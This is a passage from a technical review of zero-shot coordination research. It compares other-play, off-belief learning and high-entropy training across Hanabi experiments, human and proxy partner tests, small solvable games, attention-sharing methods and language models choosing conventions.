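Relabelling colours can't fully explain the use of rank hints. Bard and colleagues' Rainbow agents also used rank hints, and they trained without relabelling. Exact off-belief learning also treats all colours alike, yet the trained agents moved towards colour hints. Nor does relabelling rule out a colour convention. One of the 12 other-play runs from 2020 settled on one, and its agents worked worst with those from the other runs.

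Agents trained with either method often use a hint to tell their partner to play the card it points out, but the two methods differ in which kind of hint means this. The general habit is therefore a better candidate for a canonical convention than either specific version. Sharing only the general habit isn't enough for good play, though, since other-play scores only 4.05 with the colour bot.

### Pairing across algorithms

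Agents trained with the same method can also misunderstand each other if their designers stop at different levels. Fukushima and Puphal paired off-belief agents from different levels, using 25 combinations of seeds for each pair of levels from 2 to 5. Those pairs averaged between 22.8 and 23.8 points, so the higher levels remain largely compatible. Level 1 paired with level 5 averaged only 18.6, less than level 1 scores with a copy of itself. In one such pair, when the level-5 agent played a card straight after a colour hint from its level-1 partner, it failed 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.8% with a level-5 partner.

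Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, proposed a score for how well agents from different algorithms play together. They call ordinary XP "intra-algorithm cross-play" because both agents come from the same algorithm. Their new score, "inter-algorithm cross-play", averages an agent's return over partners from every other algorithm in a chosen pool. In their Hanabi tests, their own method, also called Any-Play, had the highest inter-algorithm score, above other-play and off-belief learning.

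Any-Play trains two agents together, a specialiser and an accommodator. The specialiser receives a random code and learns a different style of play for each code. The accommodator doesn't see the code and learns to recognise the style from the specialiser's actions and respond well to it. An accommodator trained with many styles is more likely to play well with a new partner.

Lucas and Allen warn that the score depends heavily on the pool. A pool full of agents built to work with strangers favours other agents of that kind. They therefore added a one-sided version in which every partner comes from one of three methods that weren't designed for strangers: SAD, independent Q-learning and value decomposition networks (a self-play method that adds up the agents' separate value estimates).

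That version is a poor test of whether a convention is canonical. Self-play partners follow arbitrary codes, so an agent with natural conventions would still misread them. A high score might also come from an agent that adapts quickly and has few conventions of its own. Lucas and Allen's explanation for off-belief learning's weak results is more relevant. They point out that a unique policy is not guaranteed to work with other policies, and that agents trained by other methods are unlikely to learn the same one.

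Hand-written agents have a similar problem. In the Hanabi competitions of 2018 and 2019, the winning score was 20.6 when agents played with copies of themselves and 13.2 when they played with other teams' agents.

### People at the table

In 2020, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot, in varying order, and the researchers told them nothing about either bot. Some decks are much harder than others, so two people played each deck, one with each bot.

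People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot, with standard errors of about 1.2. The other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. If the bots were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about four times in a thousand.

Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play bot and 85% with the self-play bot, but kept the points they had scored. Under the published rules those games would score zero, so the averages would have been at most 13.75 and 3.75, even if every other game had been perfect. The test used only one agent of each kind, so it doesn't show how other runs would have done. For comparison, Hu and colleagues mention an earlier hand-written agent, designed to play well with people, that averaged about 15.

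Hu and colleagues chose the self-play bot for its high XP. It averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed. Those agents had evidently learned compatible habits, but the habits made little sense to people.

People may also dislike playing with an agent that scores well. Lucas and Allen describe experiments by Siu and colleagues (2021) in which Hanabi players reacted badly to a learned agent with excellent XP. The players strongly preferred a rule-based agent, although Fukushima and colleagues note that the two kinds of agent scored about the same.

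Fukushima and colleagues also reanalysed 2,040 games between 228 people and three hand-written agents. Two of the agents, Full and Intentional, choose hints to prompt a particular action from the person. The third, Outer, gives informative hints without aiming for a particular action.

| Partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% |
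| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% |

The predictions again use only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. People took about the same risks with all three partners, as though a hint usually meant "play this". When they played a card straight after a hint from Outer, they failed 31% of the time, compared with about 8% for the other two.

This supports the idea that people bring this reading to the game, even with a partner that doesn't use it. Two participants made more than half of the plays, but the differences between partners were similar when each participant was weighted equally. The differences also appeared among people who played with more than one of the agents.

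### A standing test with imitations of people

Tests with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built agents called human proxies to stand in for people. The team collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website whose players follow the H-Group conventions, a published set of strategies.

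Copying alone produced fragile agents. The two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with their own copies, because they met positions that were rare in the human games. The researchers therefore continued training with self-play, using a loss with two parts:

loss = (1 − w) × the ordinary self-play loss + w × the distance from the clone's choices

The weight w controls how closely the agent must follow human habits. After this training, the two-player proxies scored zero in at most 0.1% of games. They still predicted 63% of human moves in games held back from training, compared with 66% and 71% for the clones they came from. They also gave hints at about the same rate as people.

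Each method in the challenge plays 1,000 games with the proxies. The researchers keep the proxies on their own server so that nobody can train against them, but have released 3,079 human games for training. These are selected two-player results:

| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The proxies' own average | 22.76 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Agent trained to partner a human clone | 19.41 | 20 |
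| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Clone of the released games | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-belief learning, which used no human games, came first, scoring only 1.7 points below the proxies' own average. Other-play's mean is 5 points below its median, so it probably did well in many games and lost all its lives in many others. Off-belief learning led other-play by about 7 points, similar to its lead with the 2021 clone bot, although the human games came from a different website.

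The challenge also tests how well agents predict human moves, measured by cross-entropy. Lower is better, and guessing evenly among all 20 actions would score 3.0. Off-belief learning scored 1.33 and other-play 7.81, which means other-play was often confident in the wrong move. But prediction is a weak guide to cooperation, since the agent trained to partner a human clone scored 10.82 on prediction yet came second when playing with the proxies.

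The leaderboard didn't include high-entropy agents, and off-belief learning had no three-player entry because trained agents weren't available. In the three-player game, other-play averaged 12.87, while the proxies themselves averaged 20.86.

### Which conventions people share with agents

You can't tell from a total score which habits two players share. Fukushima and Puphal compared habits one situation at a time, using 9,017 plays from 425 games on hanab.live and the same measure as for the off-belief agents. In this table, "advantage" is the predicted failure rate minus the actual rate, in percentage points. The last row overlaps with the others.

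| Card played | Share, level 5 | Share, people | Advantage, level 5 | Advantage, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner just named its colour | 40.4% | 29.0% | 40.3 | 40.9 |
| Partner just named its rank | 24.3% | 24.5% | 11.9 | 20.1 |
| Partner hinted it earlier | 33.7% | 41.1% | 6.4 | 16.8 |
| Newest card, no hints | 0.8% | 2.9% | 23.5 | 48.8 |
| Partner just named the colour of a different card | 0.3% | 2.6% | 13.7 | 61.3 |

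People and level-5 agents have almost identical results in the first row, even though the agents trained without human data. The last row includes the finesse, a convention from the hanab.live community. Alice points out one card, and Bob understands that he should play a different one, from a position in his hand that the convention fixes. People made 193 such plays with cards that had received no hint. Based on the literal information, 69.6% of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 5.7% did.

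No level of off-belief learning came close to matching people in this situation. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the method may be unable to represent such a hint. Agents at each level can use only what the previous level's hints reveal. If those hints concern the cards they point out, the agents have little reason to play a different card.

Adding levels beyond the second doesn't clearly bring the agents closer to people. Fukushima and Puphal divided the plays into 21 finer situations and set aside 11 in which people had a larger advantage than agents at every level. In the remaining ten, the average difference between agents and people fell from 15.9 points at level 1 to 4.1 at level 2, with no statistically clear improvement by level 5. The agreement is weaker across all 21 situations, where the level-2 difference is 10.2 points.

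Similar advantages also don't prove that two players would understand each other. Both might play risky cards successfully but rely on different cues, and only a game between them would reveal the difference.

The hanab.live community teaches its conventions, so even players who barely know each other can share them. Pairs who had played together only once, and who rarely appeared elsewhere in the sample, still had an advantage of 22.1 points, compared with 26.2 for the whole sample. They probably learned the same system before they met.

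The finesse appears to depend on such teaching. In Fukushima and colleagues' data, people paired with the hand-written agents failed 84% of the time when they played a card no hint had pointed out, more than the 72% predicted. The habit of playing a card after a colour hint has better support, because off-belief agents learned it without the manual.

Fukushima and Puphal also trained a clone on 1,700 human games and tested it with a level-5 partner. It kept the common habit of playing a card after a colour hint. But when the partner had just named the colour of a different card, the clone's plays failed slightly more often than predicted, whereas people had an advantage of 61 points. A clone of level-5 agents, trained on a similar number of games, kept most of their habits, so the human clone probably lost the finesse because that situation is rare in its training data.

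If the challenge's proxies have the same weakness, off-belief learning's score of 21.04 overstates how well it would work with the people the proxies imitate. The proxies learned from about 60 times as many two-player games and had further training, so they may have kept more, but Fukushima and Puphal didn't test them.

### Does agreement between runs carry over?

Defenders of these methods can reply that zero-shot coordination was only meant to produce agreement between agents designed for it. By that standard, other-play's score of 8.55 with a human clone is not a failure. This defence is weaker for the colour bot, because other-play itself sometimes produces agents that signal by colour.

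In 2020, Hu and colleagues described XP as an easy way to judge whether a method might work with people, and considered a high XP necessary for playing well with them. In 2021, Hu and colleagues wrote that off-belief learning's gains carried over to human-like partners, and said this validated the "ZSC hypothesis".

Their Hanabi results only partly support this. Ranking the seven rows of the first table by XP gives the same order as ranking them by score with the clone bot, except for other-play. Other-play had an XP of 21.77, higher than level 1 of off-belief learning (20.85) and k-level reasoning (17.17), but scored 4 to 5 points lower than either of them with the clone bot. The k-level result is also evidence that a very high XP isn't necessary for scoring well with the clone bot.

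In the three-player game, the cross-play score rose by half a point between levels 2 and 4 of off-belief learning, while the score with a three-player clone stayed at about 14. Off-belief agents may already have most of what they share with people by level 2, as the comparison of single situations also suggests.

The evidence that off-belief agents play well with people comes from two independent sets of clones, which are models trained to imitate human players. Dizdarević and colleagues say that their proxies still need validation in games with human players. Off-belief learning's lead with people remains a prediction until researchers test its agents with human players, as they tested other-play agents with the board game club.

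## Where the methods give different unique answers

In a game small enough to solve exactly, training noise can't affect the result. If two methods each give a unique answer to such a game and the answers differ, the task alone doesn't determine the convention. Several games from earlier sections are small enough for this test.

### The same games, solved three ways

The table gives the average score of two agents trained separately with the same method. For off-belief learning, π₀ chooses uniformly among the legal actions, T is close to zero, and players who act simultaneously move in a fixed order. For high entropy, α is above the threshold and greedification splits exact ties evenly, as Forkel and colleagues define it. † marks values calculated from the method's definition. The other values follow from published results.

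| Game | Other-play | Off-belief learning | High entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions, one of them safe | 1 | 1† | 1 |
| Cat-and-dog, barrier costs 5 | 5† | 5 | 5 or 1, depending on α† |
| Cat-and-dog, barrier costs 8 | 2 | 2† | 1 |
| Ten levers, one worth 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11† | 0.11† |
| Two unequal levers | 4† | 4 or 3, depending on move order† | 4 or 2, depending on α† |
| Two levers, two rounds | 0, or 0.5 with a shared tie-break | 0† | 0† |
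| Ten levers, two rounds | −0.7† | −1.6† | −1.6† |
| Five interchangeable cards | 0.2 | 0.2† | 0.2 |

The methods give the same answer in the first row, where a safe action earns 1 whatever the partner does, and in the last row, where nothing in the task can help players match. In most of the other games, at least one method gives a different answer.

### How off-belief learning misses the 0.9 lever

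In the ten-lever game, other-play agents always pull the tenth lever, which is worth 0.9, while the others are worth 1. Suppose instead that both designers use off-belief learning and that Alice moves first, without Bob seeing her move.

1. Bob assumes that Alice pulled each lever with probability 1/10. Each 1-point lever is therefore worth 0.1 to him, and the tenth lever is worth 0.09.
2. With T close to zero, he avoids the tenth lever and pulls each of the others with probability 1/9.
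3. Alice expects Bob to do this, so each of the nine levers is worth 1/9 to her and the tenth is worth almost nothing. She spreads her choice over the same nine, and they match one time in nine.
4. At level 2, Bob assumes that Alice followed the level-1 policy. The tenth lever now looks even worse to him, so nothing changes at this level or any later one.

Raising the temperature doesn't help. If a partner pulls the tenth lever no more than 10% of the time, that lever is worth at most 0.09 and each of the others at least 0.1. The softmax then gives the tenth lever a probability below 10%, so the same reasoning applies to the next player and the next level.

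High entropy leads to the same result in theory, because greedification leaves the nine better levers exactly tied. In a trained network, tiny differences would break the tie, so each run would settle on one lever. Agents from the same run would score 1 with each other but match agents from other runs only about one time in nine.

Other-play succeeds because it compares complete joint policies, so it can move both players to the tenth lever together. The other two methods evaluate each player's actions separately, and the tenth lever is the worst choice with a partner who acts at random.

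An other-play agent and an off-belief agent never match in this game, so they score 0 together. Both methods give a unique policy, and neither makes an error by its own standard. One lever stands out, but for the agents to coordinate on it, their designers also have to agree that standing out matters more than its slightly lower payoff.

Pairing agents from methods that give different answers doesn't always cause failure. In the cat-and-dog game with an 8-point barrier, an Alice trained with other-play or off-belief learning removes the barrier, while a high-entropy Alice ends the game for 1 point. A Bob from any of the three methods guesses correctly once he sees the pet, so mixed pairs score 2 or 1, depending only on which method trained Alice.

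### What the designers still have to choose

Each method needs some input besides the rules of the game.

| Method | Input | When it changes the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Other-play | Set of symmetries | When a missing or extra relabelling affects which policies tie or work together |
| Other-play | Tie-break | When incompatible policies tie for best |
| Off-belief learning | Reference policy π₀ | When π₀ depends on private information, or when players can't see each other's past moves |
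| Off-belief learning | Move order | Only when players act at the same moment |
| Off-belief learning | Temperature T | When players become too unreliable to be worth helping |
| Off-belief learning | Number of levels | When the moves at one level reveal something the level below couldn't use |
| High entropy | Coefficient α | Below the threshold, and sometimes above it |
| High entropy | Network and training settings | When they move the threshold |

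Hu and colleagues note that every reference policy π₀ that ignores private information leads to the same level-1 policy, but their argument requires that players see each other's past moves. When designers represent simultaneous moves as sequential, the second player can't see the first move, so that player's belief about it comes entirely from π₀.

In the ten-lever game, suppose π₀ first chooses between the two kinds of lever, 1-point and 0.9-point, with equal probability, then picks a lever of that kind at random. This policy uses no private information and treats the nine 1-point levers alike. Bob now thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice pulled the tenth lever, the 0.9-point one, so he expects 0.45 points from pulling it and about 0.06 from pulling any other. He pulls the tenth lever, Alice does too, and they score 0.9. The same happens with any π₀ that treats the other nine levers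 alike and pulls the tenth more than about 11% of the time. "Choose at random" can therefore mean choosing evenly among levers or among kinds of lever, and agents whose designers interpret it differently would score nothing together.

Move order matters even in the three-action game. If the designers agree on the order, off-belief learning always scores 1 because the second player takes the safe action. The first player then earns 1 from any action, and so chooses at random. But if each designer puts their own agent first, both agents choose at random and their average score falls to about 0.56.

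In the 8-point cat-and-dog game, removing the barrier is Alice's most likely action only if the temperature T is below about 4, which is also the limit for α under high entropy. Designers can therefore choose from a wide range of temperatures that lead to the same choice.

**The entropy coefficient** α can matter even when training has only one possible result. In the game with two unequal levers, matching scores 4 on lever 1 and 3 on lever 2, and lever 1 is better for Alice only if Bob pulls it more than 60% of the time. The balance formula has a single solution whenever α is above 1.25. Between 1.25 and about 3.7, Bob pulls lever 1 often enough that greedified agents both choose it and score 4. Above about 3.7, Bob acts so randomly that Alice's best response is lever 2, while his is still lever 1, so the greedified agents mismatch and score 2.

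Similarly, in the cat-and-dog game with a 5-point barrier, Alice removes the barrier if α is between about 8.1 and 9.5 and ends the game if α is higher. In both games, designers would probably find the better policy if they raised α gradually and stopped once their own runs agreed, but they would miss it if they chose a very large α.

### What could determine a convention

If one joint policy scores higher than all others, every symmetry must leave it unchanged, because relabelling it would otherwise produce a second policy with the same score. Its other-play value therefore equals its self-play value, so exact other-play finds it, as does exact self-play. Off-belief learning and training with high entropy can miss it, as they do in the game with unequal levers.

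Agents can also coordinate through grounded signalling, such as removing the barrier in the cat-and-dog game. Other-play and off-belief learning both find this policy when removing the barrier carries an 8-point penalty. High-entropy training finds it only when informing Bob is worthwhile even if he responds fairly unreliably.

Agents can also form a convention by working out why a sensible partner would make a move, which is the purpose of the higher levels of off-belief learning. One example is Tiny Hanabi, one of the games that Hayler and colleagues gave to language models. Alice and Bob each hold card 1 or card 2 and see only their own. Alice plays A, B or C, and then Bob chooses from the same three moves.

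If both play B, they score 8. If Alice plays A or C, Bob earns 10 by answering A when their cards are the same and C when they differ, and a wrong answer earns nothing. There is one exception: if Alice plays C with card 2 and Bob holds card 1, they score 0 whatever he answers. Off-belief learning with a low temperature then develops as follows:

- *Level 1.* Bob learns nothing about Alice's card from her move, so signalling with A earns 5 on average. C earns 7.5 if she holds card 1 and 2.5 if she holds card 2. She always plays B, and they score 8.
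- *Level 2.* A level-1 Alice very rarely plays C, but when she does, she almost certainly holds card 1. Bob can therefore interpret C, and Alice uses it to earn 10 with card 1. With card 2 she still plays B, so the average is 9.
- *Level 3.* At level 2, playing A is a smaller mistake with card 2 than with card 1. Bob therefore takes A to mean card 2, and they score 10 with either card.

This code follows from the one combination in which C can't work, so no one has to choose it. Hayler and colleagues also used a version without the exception, in which A and C are interchangeable for Alice. In that version, off-belief learning stays at 8 points at every level, because neither move reveals more about card 1 than about card 2. The calculation assumes exact beliefs about moves that an agent almost never makes. A trained network would have to learn those beliefs from very few examples, the same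 weakness that let codes appear in the cat-and-dog experiments.

Exact other-play also finds the 10-point code in the original version, because no other policy scores as much. In a larger game, such as full Hanabi, many inference-based policies may be equally or almost equally good. Other-play and high entropy allow such conventions but don't build them in a set order.

In other tasks, players can use chance events within an episode to break a symmetry. In the two-round game with ten levers, players who match in round one can choose the same lever again in round two. Other-play learns to do this. Off-belief learning from a uniform π₀ doesn't, because the second player assumes that the partner's hidden move in round two is random, whatever happened in round one. All levers then look equally good, so the level 1 policy is as random as π₀, and later levels don't improve on it. High entropy also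 leaves the players choosing at random.

Hayler and colleagues also expect off-belief learning to discard conventions that players form during an interaction. A designer can prevent this by choosing π₀ differently. If π₀ repeats the matched lever more often than it pulls any other, agents in every run learn to repeat it. But in the version with two levers, agents learn to repeat if π₀ repeats 60% of the time and to switch if it repeats 40% of the time. Each π₀ gives a unique policy, but the designer effectively selects that policy by choosing π₀.

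The remaining conventions depend on symmetries that nothing in the task can break. "Light on" could mean cat or dog, and any of five interchangeable cards could be the one to pick, so none of the three methods can choose between them consistently. Treutlein and colleagues deliberately limited their formal problem to information in the task's structure, leaving out the outside meanings and social norms that people often use. Other researchers have tried to give agents some of those cues.

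### Matching a hint to the card it resembles

Ma and colleagues looked for a cue in the features that actions and observations share. In their card-guessing game, a player who needs to point out card 2B might show another 2B, or at least a card with a 2 or a B. Most networks can't easily learn this rule because they take the cards as input and produce a list of values, one per action, with nothing to indicate that the third value, for example, belongs to a card marked 2B.

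The researchers instead gave the network the features of one possible action together with the cards. An attention layer, which compares every input with every other, helped the network estimate the value of that action, and the program repeated this for each action. The agents still trained by ordinary self-play, and the program shuffled the cards so that the agents couldn't use positions as a code.

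Across 20 training runs, XP averaged 0.37, compared with 0.35 for other-play, 0.27 for a standard network and 0.28 for random play. The agents fell into two groups. Those in the first group showed the card most similar to the target and scored 0.77 with one another, while those in the second showed the least similar card and scored 0.71. Pairs from different groups scored almost nothing. If the runs had split evenly between the groups, the overall average would be (0.77 + 0.71)/4 = 0.37, which matches the observed average.

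The new network reduced a very large number of possible codes to two, but didn't determine which to use. People generally use the one based on similarity. Ten students gave hints in 150 games, and agents from the similarity group understood them 77% of the time, slightly more often than other students did (75%). These agents also chose the same card as the human guesser in 81% of games. The researchers didn't pair people with agents from the dissimilarity group, which would presumably have done very badly. The good result with people therefore depends on someone picking the group that plays as people do.

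Agents in the similarity group also made a subtler inference. Suppose Alice holds 1B and 3C, Bob holds 1B and 2A, and the target is 2A. Neither of Alice's cards resembles the target, so she shows 3C. Bob can infer that the target is 2A, because Alice would have shown 1B if it were 1B. The agents solved this case every time, both with their own partners and with others from the group.

The way designers encode the features also matters. In another version, each player has three cards numbered from 0 to 19. When the program encoded the numbers as unrelated symbols, XP was only 0.36. With an encoding that places nearby numbers close together, agents again formed two groups, with XP of 0.92 and 0.93 inside them. One group matched the lowest card in one hand with the lowest in the other, and the second matched the lowest with the highest. The designers introduced this closeness between numbers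 through the encoding. Under the game's rules a guess is either right or wrong, so when the card is 3, guessing 4 is no better than guessing 17.

### Watching where the partner looks

Benintendi and colleagues add a cue that arises during the game. Their method, MATE (October 2026), builds on other-play and needs the list of symmetries. In the five-card matching game, the players have seven steps to deliberate before they choose.

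1. At each step, an agent receives a map of where its partner's network directed its attention one step earlier. The program translates this map into the agent's own relabelled view.
2. During training, an object detector identifies the cards, and the program adds up the agent's attention on each one.
3. An extra loss trains the agent to attend to the cards that its partner will attend to next. A card that the partner turns to d steps later gets a weight proportional to 0.9ᵈ, so the nearest future counts most.

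The agents' attention gradually settles on the same card, which they then choose. Over 48 runs, they matched 87% of the time with their own partners and 82% with partners from other runs. The chosen card can differ from game to game, so the players break this symmetry within an episode, as they do with the matched lever in the two-round game.

Every part of the method was necessary. Without the relabelling, agents always matched their own partners but matched strangers no more often than chance. Agents did no better than with other-play alone when they couldn't see each other's attention, or when they could see it but trained without the extra loss.

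The signal isn't grounded in the sense used for off-belief learning, although Benintendi and colleagues call it grounded in the environment and the attention does fall on real objects. The rules of the game don't require a player to pick the card they attend to. Agents learn to treat attention as a sign of which card a player will pick because the designers added a loss that encourages it, which is why the result without the loss matters.

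Separate designers would therefore have to agree that their agents will produce attention maps, share them in a common format and identify the same kinds of objects. The experiments don't test how much variation the method tolerates, because the paired agents differed only in their seeds. The experiments also include no human partners, although the idea comes from the way people follow each other's gaze.

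The advantage was less clear in OvercookedV2, a richer task. MATE had an XP of 132.2 and other-play had 116.8, a difference not much larger than its margin of error. The agents' views overlapped for only about 262 of the 400 steps in each game, so they often had no shared object to attend to.

### When the cue is a word

Language models have many more outside cues, because they are given a description of the task in words whose meanings they have learned. In their November 2026 study, Hayler and colleagues asked several models to write programs for two players who must pass each other in a tunnel with room for only one in the middle. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a rule that makes the player heading right wait, while GPT-5.2 wrote one that gives that player priority. Each rule works when both players use it. If the players use different rules, they either both wait or both try to enter, and neither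 gets through. Both models described their rule as one that others would arrive at independently.

Several models tried alphabetical order as a neutral way to choose a code in other games, but this doesn't settle the choice either, because the order depends on the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat). Models that put "cat" before "dog" also disagreed about the light. Some put "on" before "off" and used "on" for the cat, while many others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and used "off" for the cat.

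As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose a short text for all designers to add to their prompts. It instructs models to reject any signal that an equivalent one could replace and any assignment of roles that could be reversed. With this text, every pairing of four models removed the barrier and scored 5 in the cat-and-dog game when the models chose their moves directly. The text was much less effective when models wrote complete programs.

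The text also discouraged useful conventions. In a ten-round version of the cat-and-dog game, players can agree on a code by seeing how earlier signals turned out. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points without the text. With the text, they spent points to reveal the answer in every round and scored exactly 50.
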